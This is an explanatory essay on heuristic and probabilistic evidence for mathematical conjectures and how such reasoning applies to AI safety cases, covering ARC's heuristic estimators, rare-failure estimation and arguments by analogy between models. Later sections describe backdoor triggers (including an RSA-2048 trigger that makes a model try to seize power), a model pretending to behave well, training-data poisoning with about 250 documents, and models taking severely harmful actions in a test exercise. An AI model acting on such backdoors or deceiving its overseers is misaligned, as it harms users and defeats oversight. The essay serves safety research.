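The probability that a number is prime depends on which class of numbers the assessor places it in. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰ and added them to a million to get 1,006,441. About 7 per cent of numbers of that size are prime, compared with 14 per cent of the odd ones and 27 per cent of those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Each figure is correct for its class, and the number is in fact prime.

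Someone assessing a conjecture may not know which features matter. For example, (1 + √2)³⁰ lies within a hundred-billionth of an integer, because adding (1 − √2)³⁰, which is only about 3 × 10⁻¹², cancels the square roots and gives an integer. An assessor who missed this could treat the number as arbitrary and conclude that it had almost no chance of being so close to an integer.

Gowers accepts that someone who doesn't know such a fact can make a reasonable judgement that happens to be wrong. This seems right, but the assessor gets no warning that the class is too crude. The claim that reasons for miracles are rare may also be biased, because mathematicians judge how rare they are from the reasons they have found, and the strangest ones may be the hardest to find. Gowers offers no justification for the no-miracle principle and calls it rather mysterious.

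### Artificial hypotheses

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same evidence can fit a sensible hypothesis and an absurd one equally well. Something is "grue" if it is green until 2050 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Gowers constructs a mathematical version, the statement that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. Every check of Goldbach's conjecture fits this statement too.

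He answers that the altered conjecture can be false without a miracle. If the primes behave as the random model predicts, 2^1,000,000,000 will be the sum of two primes in an enormous number of ways. A search that finds no sign of a miracle therefore supports Goldbach's conjecture but not the altered version.

This answer depends on what counts as a miracle. Gowers roughly defines one as an event that is very improbable given what we know and has a simple description. He then connects simplicity with naturalness. A statement is more natural if it contains fewer arbitrary constants, such as 2^1,000,000,000 in a statement about sums of primes, with which it has no special connection. The 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis is not arbitrary in this way, because it marks the line about which the zeta function's non-trivial zeros are symmetric.

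The natural guess can change with knowledge. If every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. The natural guess for six is 32. But a geometrical argument shows that there are never more than n⁴ regions, a limit that repeated doubling would eventually exceed. The simplest polynomial that fits the first five values gives 31, which is correct.

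Gowers estimates that the polynomial had a 75 per cent chance of being right before anyone drew the sixth point, and that if it was wrong, there was still a one in six chance of getting 31. By Bayes's formula, getting 31 raises the probability that the polynomial is right to 18/19, or about 95 per cent.

Mathematicians can dismiss a special exception at 2^1,000,000,000 as unnatural partly because nobody designed the primes. An AI assessor can rely less on naturalness, because people can put arbitrary exceptions into a model. An attacker who plants a backdoor, for example, has good reason to choose a trigger that nobody would think natural.

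### Where the predictions failed

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's simplest model is wrong about short intervals. The model predicts that an interval of length (ln x)³ near a large number x contains about (ln x)² primes, with a percentage error that vanishes as x grows. Maier showed that, infinitely often, such an interval contains at least about half a per cent more primes than predicted, and infinitely often it falls short by some other fixed percentage.

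The cause is again divisibility by small primes. For example, 210 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so each of these four primes divides a multiple of 210 plus k exactly when it divides k. Every number from 2 to 10 is divisible by at least one of them, so of the ten numbers after any positive multiple of 210, only the first can be prime. On average, ten consecutive numbers include about 2.3 that are divisible by none of the four primes. Maier used products of many more primes to show that similar imbalances persist in much longer intervals.

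Conjectures with good support can also contradict each other, as do two conjectures about primes in a 1923 paper by Hardy and Littlewood. The first is that every pattern of gaps that small divisors do not rule out occurs infinitely often among the primes. The second is that no later stretch of y consecutive numbers contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to y. The second seems plausible because primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and nobody has found an exception.

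In 1973 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures cannot both be true, by showing that some permitted patterns are denser than the primes at the start of the number line. A later computer search found such a pattern with 447 numbers in a stretch of 3,159, while the first 3,159 numbers contain only 446 primes. If the first conjecture is true, infinitely many stretches have primes in all 447 positions, so the second conjecture is false. The first such stretch probably lies beyond 10¹⁷⁴, so direct checking would not have found it.

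Most mathematicians now believe the first conjecture and reject the second. The first comes from the corrected random model, which has passed many numerical tests. The second depends mainly on checked cases, and it can fail without any unlikely coincidence if the primes follow the model.

### Whether repair should lower trust

In the 1990s Andrew Granville repaired Cramér's model by removing every multiple of the small primes, up to about ln x, and then selecting each remaining number at random with a higher probability than in Cramér's model. William Banks, Kevin Ford and Terence Tao later proposed another version, which randomizes which numbers are removed for each small prime.

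Gowers writes that the model's few exceptions are subtle and well understood, and do not reduce confidence in a suitably adjusted principle. This seems right for Goldbach's conjecture. Maier's result has the same cause as the corrections mathematicians had already made when counting sums, and the repair leaves the prediction for 1,000,000 at 5,417. A repair that only made an exception for short intervals would have deserved less trust, because it would have given no reason to expect the model to work elsewhere.

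But the failure should lower trust in predictions that nobody has tested. Cramér's model had given probability 1 to a false statement about intervals. The repaired version also gives a different prediction for the largest gaps between neighbouring primes. Cramér expected the largest gaps near x to be about (ln x)², while Granville's version suggests that they sometimes reach at least 1.12 times that. Apart from gaps between the first few primes, the largest ratio of a gap to (ln x)² that anyone has found is about 0.92, so the data are not yet evidence for the repaired version over Cramér's.

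### Belief that mathematics is consistent

Mathematicians can carry out almost all of mathematics within set theory, but if its axioms contradicted one another, any statement, true or false, could be proved from them. Paseau explains why nobody can remove this worry with a proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A stronger theory can prove it, but then mathematicians have to justify believing the stronger theory.

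The support for the axioms' consistency therefore has to be non-deductive. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms heavily for more than a century with no known contradiction, and science successfully relies on the mathematics built on them. The absence of a contradiction has the usual weakness of evidence from a long run, since the shortest derivation of one might be longer than any that people have tried. The proof that the checker con-leche cannot accept a false theorem assumes that set theory is consistent, so even the assurance behind the Riemann hypothesis depends partly on this evidence.

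## Heuristic arguments about neural networks

A neural network with fixed weights is a mathematical object, like the sequence of primes. Mathematicians estimate how many pairs of primes add up to a million by presuming independence and then correcting for known connections. The Alignment Research Center wants to use the same method to estimate how often a network will misbehave. Mathematicians do this informally and rely on judgement to tell good arguments from bad ones. The Center expects the structure of a large network to be too complex for people to understand fully, so it wants a program to do this instead.

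### What a heuristic estimator does

A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and if the proof fails, it leaves the statement undecided. Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, which later arguments may revise. The estimator only combines the arguments it receives, so finding them is a separate task.

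*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each of the twenty digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact total.

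In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six conditions that a good estimator should meet:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
3. Anyone who can prove that a quantity is at least zero can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
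4. Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
6. If no argument gives a reason to connect X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y. This is the presumption of independence.

They knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they could state the fourth and sixth only informally. For example, an estimator that always returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest values proved possible breaks the second condition. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the four must add up to 1. The midpoint estimator gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2.

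The list does not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. In the example of the digits, the first proof moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true total of 78. A developer could therefore mislead a reviewer with correct arguments alone, for example by submitting proofs only for the digits above 4.5 to raise the estimate. The reviewer needs to know who chose the arguments, just as the reader of a primality test needs to know who chose the bases.

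### Errors that the estimator could have predicted

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If you expect the next argument to raise your estimate, you should raise it now. In one version of this principle, which they call iterated estimation, an estimator with few arguments should predict that having more would leave its estimate, on average, unchanged. For example, before it is given the proof about √101, its prediction of its next estimate should be 90.

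An estimator could meet this condition trivially by following a special rule for questions about its own output. The paper therefore also tries an external test, which requires the estimator's errors over a stated range of problems to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. The paper applies this test to the average product of several related quantities that follow a joint bell-curve distribution. Even in this case, computing a linear estimator that passes exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT puzzle. Estimators that pass approximately are sometimes easy to compute, but the paper leaves the general case open. A practical estimator may therefore have to make some errors that a simple check could have predicted.

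### A worked example

Suppose a circuit has three input bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 if a or b is 1, and another outputs 1 if a or c is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if both gates do. Each gate outputs 1 for three quarters of the possible inputs, so if we presume that the gates are independent, the circuit outputs 1 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or 56.25 per cent.

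Now someone points out that both gates read a. When a is 1, which happens half the time, both gates output 1. When a is 0, both gates output 1 only if b and c are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The corrected estimate is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. The correction of 1/16 is the covariance of the two gates, meaning the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The gates share no other input, so 5/8 is exact, which you can confirm by listing the eight possible inputs.

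Missing a correlation between events can cause a much larger error when the events are rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need roughly 10¹⁸ samples to measure this directly, but only about 3 million to estimate the three rates and multiply them. But if the same inputs satisfy all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

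### Failures too rare to sample

A developer might accept the risk of a missed connection because random sampling gives so little information about rare failures. Sometimes we can estimate an output's probability from a function's structure even when no search could find an input that produces it. For example, SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives each value a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use this example to argue that estimation can succeed where a search for failures would not. Testers would have the same difficulty finding an input that triggers a backdoor if the trigger were secret.

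Wu and Hilton compared four methods of estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). They used models with one, two and four layers and fed them eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Spanish. The tokens they tested had true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

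Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the token more likely, sampled those inputs more often, and corrected for the oversampling. If an input is sampled 1,000 times as often as normal, each success with it counts as one thousandth of a success.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the model's internal activity just before the output for many inputs and split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across the inputs. It presumed that the parts were also independent, so it paired every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would lead to the token. The fourth method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

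Both importance sampling methods beat the method based on independence, which beat the bell curve method. The bell curve method did barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi, who worked at the Center until January 2025, considers this a negative result for the Center's approach. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the losing method because importance sampling works only if its search finds inputs that cause the failure. Both points seem right. The losing method is not yet useful, but the experiment did not test it on a trigger that no search could find. The experiment also covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently, whereas serious harm would usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

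Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's scoring adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu also point out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x completely determines x². On rare tokens, the method based on independence mostly overestimated the true rates.

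Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare steps and multiplying the probabilities of those steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than the older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimates are usually preferable in a safety case. But the presumption of independence doesn't guarantee them, and in the example of the three conditions its estimate is far too low.

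### Trying to beat random sampling

In 2025 the Center adopted a more specific goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that a program can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same computing time. The same explanation must work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation for only one question could just contain the answer.

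The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it comes from the network's structure and does not generalise from examples. The Center illustrates the difference with a network that has 2ⁿ possible inputs. An argument suggests that its average output is 0, but a program tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the argument connects the 100 inputs with the others. If the network always outputs 1, someone has to supply the reason before the estimate can change. In instance checking, by contrast, the cases raise our confidence even though we don't know the reason.

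The first large success came in 2026, on networks with random weights. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages, variances and more complicated correlations layer by layer, without running the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as N samples would take.

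The method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because the Center has not optimised it for real hardware. More seriously, it relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular complicated correlations important, and the method does not track them. The Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which the Center expects to be much harder, would be to update the explanation each time training changes the network. Until someone can do this, the company with the new language model cannot use such an estimate in its safety case.

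### A conjecture that explanations exist

The programme assumes that something like Gowers's no-coincidence principle holds for neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this assumption into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ended in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

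The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that accepts some reasonably short explanation for each circuit with the property, and accepts no explanation at all for 99 per cent of random circuits. If the 99 per cent were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, for example, that every 3-SAT puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. The Center's conjecture is weaker because it lets the program make some mistakes.

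Those mistakes would matter in a safety case. The Center describes a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Such a circuit has the property by chance about 37 per cent of the time. The program has to accept the circuits that have the property, but their structure looks no different from that of the rest, so it will accept those too. It would then be wrong about roughly 63 per cent of these circuits. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are rare among random ones. But training doesn't pick networks at random, so a low error rate on random circuits doesn't imply a low error rate on trained networks.

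The Center writes that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

### Explanations that people can read

Interpretability researchers also look inside a model for the reasons behind its behaviour. Like a heuristic argument, their evidence does not rest only on how the model acts in tests, so it is valuable if the model can recognise a test. But they usually want a partial account that a person can understand, while the Center wants a complete account, written in a formal language, that a program can turn into an estimate. This account may be as long as the network and just as unreadable.

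A partial explanation of a model's behaviour can miss all of its dangerous answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find a mechanism that correctly predicts a model's response to 99 per cent of prompts and never produces a dangerous answer. All the dangerous answers could still be in the other 1 per cent. If the model gives one dangerous answer per million prompts, these make up one in 10,000 of the unexplained responses. By itself, the explanation supports an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, which is no better than the bound from 300 trials without a dangerous answer.

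Researchers can sometimes detect an incomplete explanation by checking its predictions against samples. In an example from the Center, a simple heuristic argument predicts that a circuit will output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 samples are enough to reveal the gap, which shows that the argument leaves something out, such as gates that share inputs. But this check works only for behaviour that is common enough to sample. If an explanation omits the cause of a one-in-a-billion failure, its predictions will almost certainly match the results of every test researchers can run.

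### Objections from a former insider

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi reports that ARC researchers usually give their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. Matolcsi's own estimate is much lower, partly because nobody has created a formal language for heuristic arguments, and doing so would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics.

Another problem is the amount of computation required. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning the theory that connects them. A program that looks for the best explanation of the model's behaviour might use up its available computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before reaching the part of the network that deceives users.

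A researcher at the Center replied in 2026 that the plan no longer requires anyone to decide which behaviours to explain first. For a network with a trillion parameters, the Center now hopes to build one explanation of about the same size during training and use it for typical questions about the network. Unstructured details would be left to the computation for each question. If building the explanation takes as much computation as training, the total doubles, which the Center considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. The plan avoids the problem of priorities by adopting a more ambitious goal. The results on random networks do not test this plan, because those networks have no learned structure to explain.

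Matolcsi also asks what an explanation may assume without explaining it. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the network contains no deeper reason. But if an explanation can simply assume that fact, it might also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, and miss a model that is only pretending. The 2026 reply is that an explanation may assume only facts about the data, and should prefer simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. This seems a good answer in principle, though the Center has not yet tried it on a real model.

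Some correlations are in the prompts rather than the network. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 in a trillion. But people who write extremely unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and no analysis of the weights can reveal how strong that tendency is.

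The Center usually answers that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model itself has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but doubts that it leaves much hope of predicting real failure rates. The doubt seems justified for a safety case, because even a perfect estimator would give the company a failure rate only for a stated distribution of prompts, and the company would still need separate evidence for the match claim. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a way to deal with real-world inputs among the ingredients for the programme.

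An example that Matolcsi credits to Paul Christiano shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. A model behaves well until its prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and then tries to seize power. Any distribution of prompts that testers construct beforehand will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so a perfect estimator would give catastrophe an astronomically small probability too. That estimate would be correct for the testers' prompts, but the model would still try to seize power once someone published the factors. Training the model to lower the estimate would be unlikely to remove this behavior, because the training signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise. According to Matolcsi, the Center accepted in 2025 that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases, but had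 not proposed one.

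## Analogy between theorems and between AI systems

The company with the new language model cannot yet calculate the model's failure rate from its weights, but it can compare the model with others. If its previous model served customers for a year without helping anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, the company will want to count that record in the new model's favour. Mathematicians reason the same way when they trust a conjecture more because someone has proved a similar one.

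### Pólya's rule

George Pólya's rule is that if A is analogous to B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. Pólya's tentative justification, as Gowers presents it, is that both statements may follow from a more general statement H. A proof of B makes H more probable, which makes A more probable.

The size of the effect depends on how plausible H was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H has a probability of 0.5, and that without H, A and B would each be true with probability 0.5, independently. The probability of A is then 0.75. Proving B raises the probability of H to 2/3 and that of A to about 0.83. If H had started at 0.1, proving B would have raised the probability of A only from 0.55 to 0.59.

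Pólya called this prior belief in H the "hope for a common ground". *Hope for a common ground, and Motifs* (2006) discusses the case he treated at greatest length, Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function sin(x)/x also equals 1 at x = 0, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler treated it as a polynomial with infinitely many roots:

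sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an x² coefficient of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². The coefficient in the known series for sin(x)/x is −1/6, so the sum must be π²/6, which is correct.

The common basis for the analogy is the Weierstrass factorisation theorem, a later result that covers both polynomials and functions like sin(x)/x. The theorem also shows where the analogy can fail, because it allows a function to have an extra factor with no roots. Multiplying sin(x)/x by e^(x²) leaves the roots and the value at 0 unchanged but changes the coefficient of x² to +5/6. Euler's method would then give a negative total for a sum of positive numbers.

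Sometimes we know in advance what the two sides of an analogy have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of engineers who predict the stresses in a planned structure by building a fluid model. This works because similar equations govern ideal fluid flow and twisting.

### What makes an analogy good

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for an argument by analogy. First, in the familiar case, the features that both cases share must be clearly connected to the conclusion being carried over. Second, the cases must have no known difference that would break this connection.

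A formula relating the corners, edges and faces of a solid illustrates both requirements. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti, 2022) compares two arguments that corners − edges + faces = 2 for every convex solid. One starts with polygons, which have one face and as many corners as edges, so corners − edges + faces = 1. By analogy, a solid should satisfy corners − edges + faces − solids = 1. There is one solid, so corners − edges + faces = 2. The conclusion is correct, but the argument rests only on how the formula looks.

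The other argument, which goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, removes one face of the cube and flattens the rest. Drawing a diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Removing a triangle from the outside takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face, which also leaves the total unchanged. The last remaining triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and adding back the removed face makes it 2. The argument doesn't depend on the solid being a cube, so it gives a much better reason to expect the same total for other convex solids.

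A solid shaped like a picture frame breaks the connection. It can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 0, and the hole prevents it from being flattened after one face is removed.

Bartha has also argued that rationality requires a kind of symmetry, so that someone who is very confident of a conclusion in the familiar case should give its analogue at least some credence. Nappo and colleagues object that this requirement treats the formula argument and the flattening argument alike, since both start from well-established facts. Their objection applies to safety cases because a developer can always find some resemblance between two models. The strength of the comparison depends on why the first model was safe.

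### The Riemann hypothesis for curves

The best-known use of analogy as evidence in mathematics concerns the Riemann hypothesis. Bombieri wrote in *The Riemann Hypothesis* that the best evidence for the hypothesis may come from a corresponding theory of curves over finite fields. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders 0 to 4 after division by 5.

In that system, the curve y² = x³ + x + 1 has two solutions each for x = 0, 2, 3 and 4, and none for x = 1. An extra point "at infinity" brings the total to 9, which is 3 more than the 5 + 1 = 6 points expected for a field of 5 elements.

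Such a curve has its own zeta function. For this curve, the zeros are the values of s for which t = 5⁻ˢ solves 1 + 3t + 5t² = 0, where the coefficient 3 is the surplus of points. Since 3² − 4 × 5 is negative, the two solutions are complex conjugates and have equal size. Their product is 1/5, so each has size 1/√5, and s therefore has real part 1/2, as in the Riemann hypothesis. With a surplus of 5, the solutions would be real numbers of different sizes, and the zeros would not have real part 1/2.

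The hypothesis for curves of this type therefore means that the surplus or shortfall is at most 2√p for a field of p elements. Under the original hypothesis, the count of primes similarly differs from its estimate by little more than a square root. Helmut Hasse proved the limit for these curves in 1934, and André Weil proved the corresponding result for all curves in the early 1940s. Pierre Deligne extended it to higher-dimensional shapes in 1973.

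Bombieri considered the analogies "too compelling to be dismissed outright". Like the Riemann zeta function, the zeta function of a curve is both a sum over objects that behave like whole numbers and a product over objects that behave like primes, and it has a symmetry that exchanges s and 1 − s.

The analogy was good but incomplete by Bartha's requirements. Sarnak's *Problems of the Millennium* (2004) describes two steps in the proof for finite fields. Mathematicians first identified the zeros with the eigenvalues of a linear transformation, the numbers by which it stretches certain directions. Deligne then placed each shape in a family of related shapes and used the family's symmetries to prove the result for every member at once. Nobody had found a transformation that would serve the same purpose for the primes. A curve's zeta function also has only finitely many zeros when written in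 terms of t, while the Riemann zeta function has infinitely many.

Some evidence suggested that the missing structure existed. The spacing of the Riemann zeta function's zeros closely matches the spacing of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, and the finite-field version of this pattern is well understood. Sarnak wrote that many mathematicians took the success of the analogue as a guide to what to expect.

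### Analogues that fail

Some functions resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the line. Ivić's *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis* discusses one that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed. It has a similar symmetry and infinitely many zeros on the line, but it also has a zero off the line, near 0.8085 + 85.6993i.

A false analogue lowers confidence if it would have followed from the same H. In the invented example, if H implied a third statement C and C proved false, H would be false too, and confidence in A would fall to 0.5, below its starting point of 0.75. Gowers adds that mathematicians can avoid this drop if C differs from A and B in a way that explains why C is false. They then replace H with a narrower statement that doesn't cover C.

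Here the difference is the product over primes, which the Davenport–Heilbronn function lacks. It combines two functions that each have such a product, and the combination can be zero where the two parts cancel, even though neither is zero there. The narrower H covers only functions with a product. The product also links the zeta function to the primes and guarantees that it has no zeros with real part above 1, where the Davenport–Heilbronn function has infinitely many. Mathematicians therefore had reasons for the restriction other than saving the conjecture, which would be a suspicious motive on its own.

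Ivić agreed that the missing product was the likely cause, but still counted the example against the hypothesis because the product's influence might not extend to the line. The Selberg zeta function has both a product and the symmetry, and its zeros obey the corresponding hypothesis. Ivić still declined to compare it closely with the Riemann zeta function, because the Selberg function grows differently and its product does not run over ordinary primes.

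An analogue can also help to judge other evidence. In 1956 D. H. Lehmer found two zeros of the zeta function less than 0.054 of the average spacing apart. Shifting the function slightly there would push both zeros off the line, and some mathematicians took this as a reason for doubt. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) replies that the eigenvalues of random unitary matrices can also be arbitrarily close together, although a theorem guarantees that they all lie on a circle. The paper concludes that no fact that also holds for these matrices can count against the hypothesis. This is a little too strong, since such a fact could still be more probable if the hypothesis were false. But close pairs of zeros occur about as often as close pairs of eigenvalues, so they give little reason for doubt.

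Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed that the common ground was real. It descends from an argument Sergei Stepanov devised for finite fields, which depends on how many times a function vanishes at the same point. The difficulty was finding a counterpart among the whole numbers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the result also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function with their own products. The Davenport–Heilbronn function combines two of these L-functions. Both therefore have all their non-trivial zeros on the line, but their combination does not, so the experts were right to discount that function.

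### An analogy that lowered confidence

Analogy can also make a conjecture less credible. Most mathematicians believe that no fast algorithm can split a large number into its prime factors, and much of internet security relies on this assumption. Factoring is probably not among the hardest problems in NP, and the same is probably true of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. In 2017 László Babai showed that an algorithm can solve graph isomorphism in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size but much more slowly than exponentially. Gowers writes that this result makes it seem more likely that factoring is also easier than it looks.

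The analogy is fairly weak by Bartha's first requirement. Babai's algorithm works by exploiting the symmetries of networks, not merely because graph isomorphism falls short of the hardest problems in NP, so his method does not carry over directly to factoring. His result does show that researchers can go decades without finding a fast algorithm for a natural problem of this kind and then find one through an unexpected idea, which justifies a small drop in confidence.

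### From one model to its successor

AI developers argue by analogy whenever they rely on an earlier model's record as evidence that a new model is safe. The analogy holds only if whatever made the earlier model safe is also present in the new one. If the earlier model was safe because it lacked hacking skill, and the new one is better at programming, that known difference undermines the analogy. If it was safe because a monitor blocked dangerous requests, the record may carry over, provided the monitor still works on the new model's outputs.

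Lee and colleagues also point out that developers often defend an AI system as no worse than an existing one that nobody ever formally certified. Even a perfect analogy would then show only that the new system is at least as safe as one whose safety was never established.

Developers can check the inference by writing down what they expect from the new model, then running identical tests on both models. Results from 2026 suggest that behaviour can change a lot between neighbouring versions. In peralice's experiment, the line identifying the task as a benchmark barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, and an assessor who assumed the same of Fable 5.2 would have been badly wrong. In Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, so the earlier model's rate was a poor estimate of the later one's.

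A developer has few past releases to learn from. Suppose five successive releases all kept some safety property, and each had the same independent chance of losing it. The 95 per cent upper bound on that chance is still about 45 per cent, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small models take little compute, so researchers often use them to learn how training affects behaviour. To apply the results to a large model, they need to know which quantity stays the same as models grow. Lee and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with scale, in which case there may be no such quantity.

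Souly and colleagues tested one inference of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training data to teach them a backdoor, which was to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This contradicted the common assumption that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

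If a safety case had applied the percentage from the smallest model to the largest, its estimate of the documents an attacker needed to poison the largest would have been more than 5,000, about 20 times the real number. The experiment supports carrying over the number of documents, at least within the tested range and for a simple backdoor. Frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor that made a model skilfully deceptive might not follow the same pattern.

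The best check is to predict the result for a larger model before testing it. A developer could fit a trend to results from four model sizes and see whether it predicts the result for the fifth. Success would support extending the trend by a similar factor, but extending it a hundredfold would need much more support.

### From planted faults to natural ones

A test's success rate on model organisms carries over to natural faults only if the test responds to the fault itself. The test may instead respond to a side effect of how researchers planted the fault.

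Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such a side effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They compared models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters before and after extra training on a narrow topic. Some were model organisms that researchers had trained to believe false facts or to give harmful advice. They measured how the extra training changed each model's internal activity on the first few words of unrelated text. Adding that change to the model's activity made the model write text resembling the extra training data. An AI investigator given these results identified the topic much more successfully than investigators that could only question the model.

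But when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the extra training data, the trace largely disappeared. The method had worked so well partly because the training was unusually narrow. A fault that arises during ordinary training, on trillions of words about many subjects, may leave no comparable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones.

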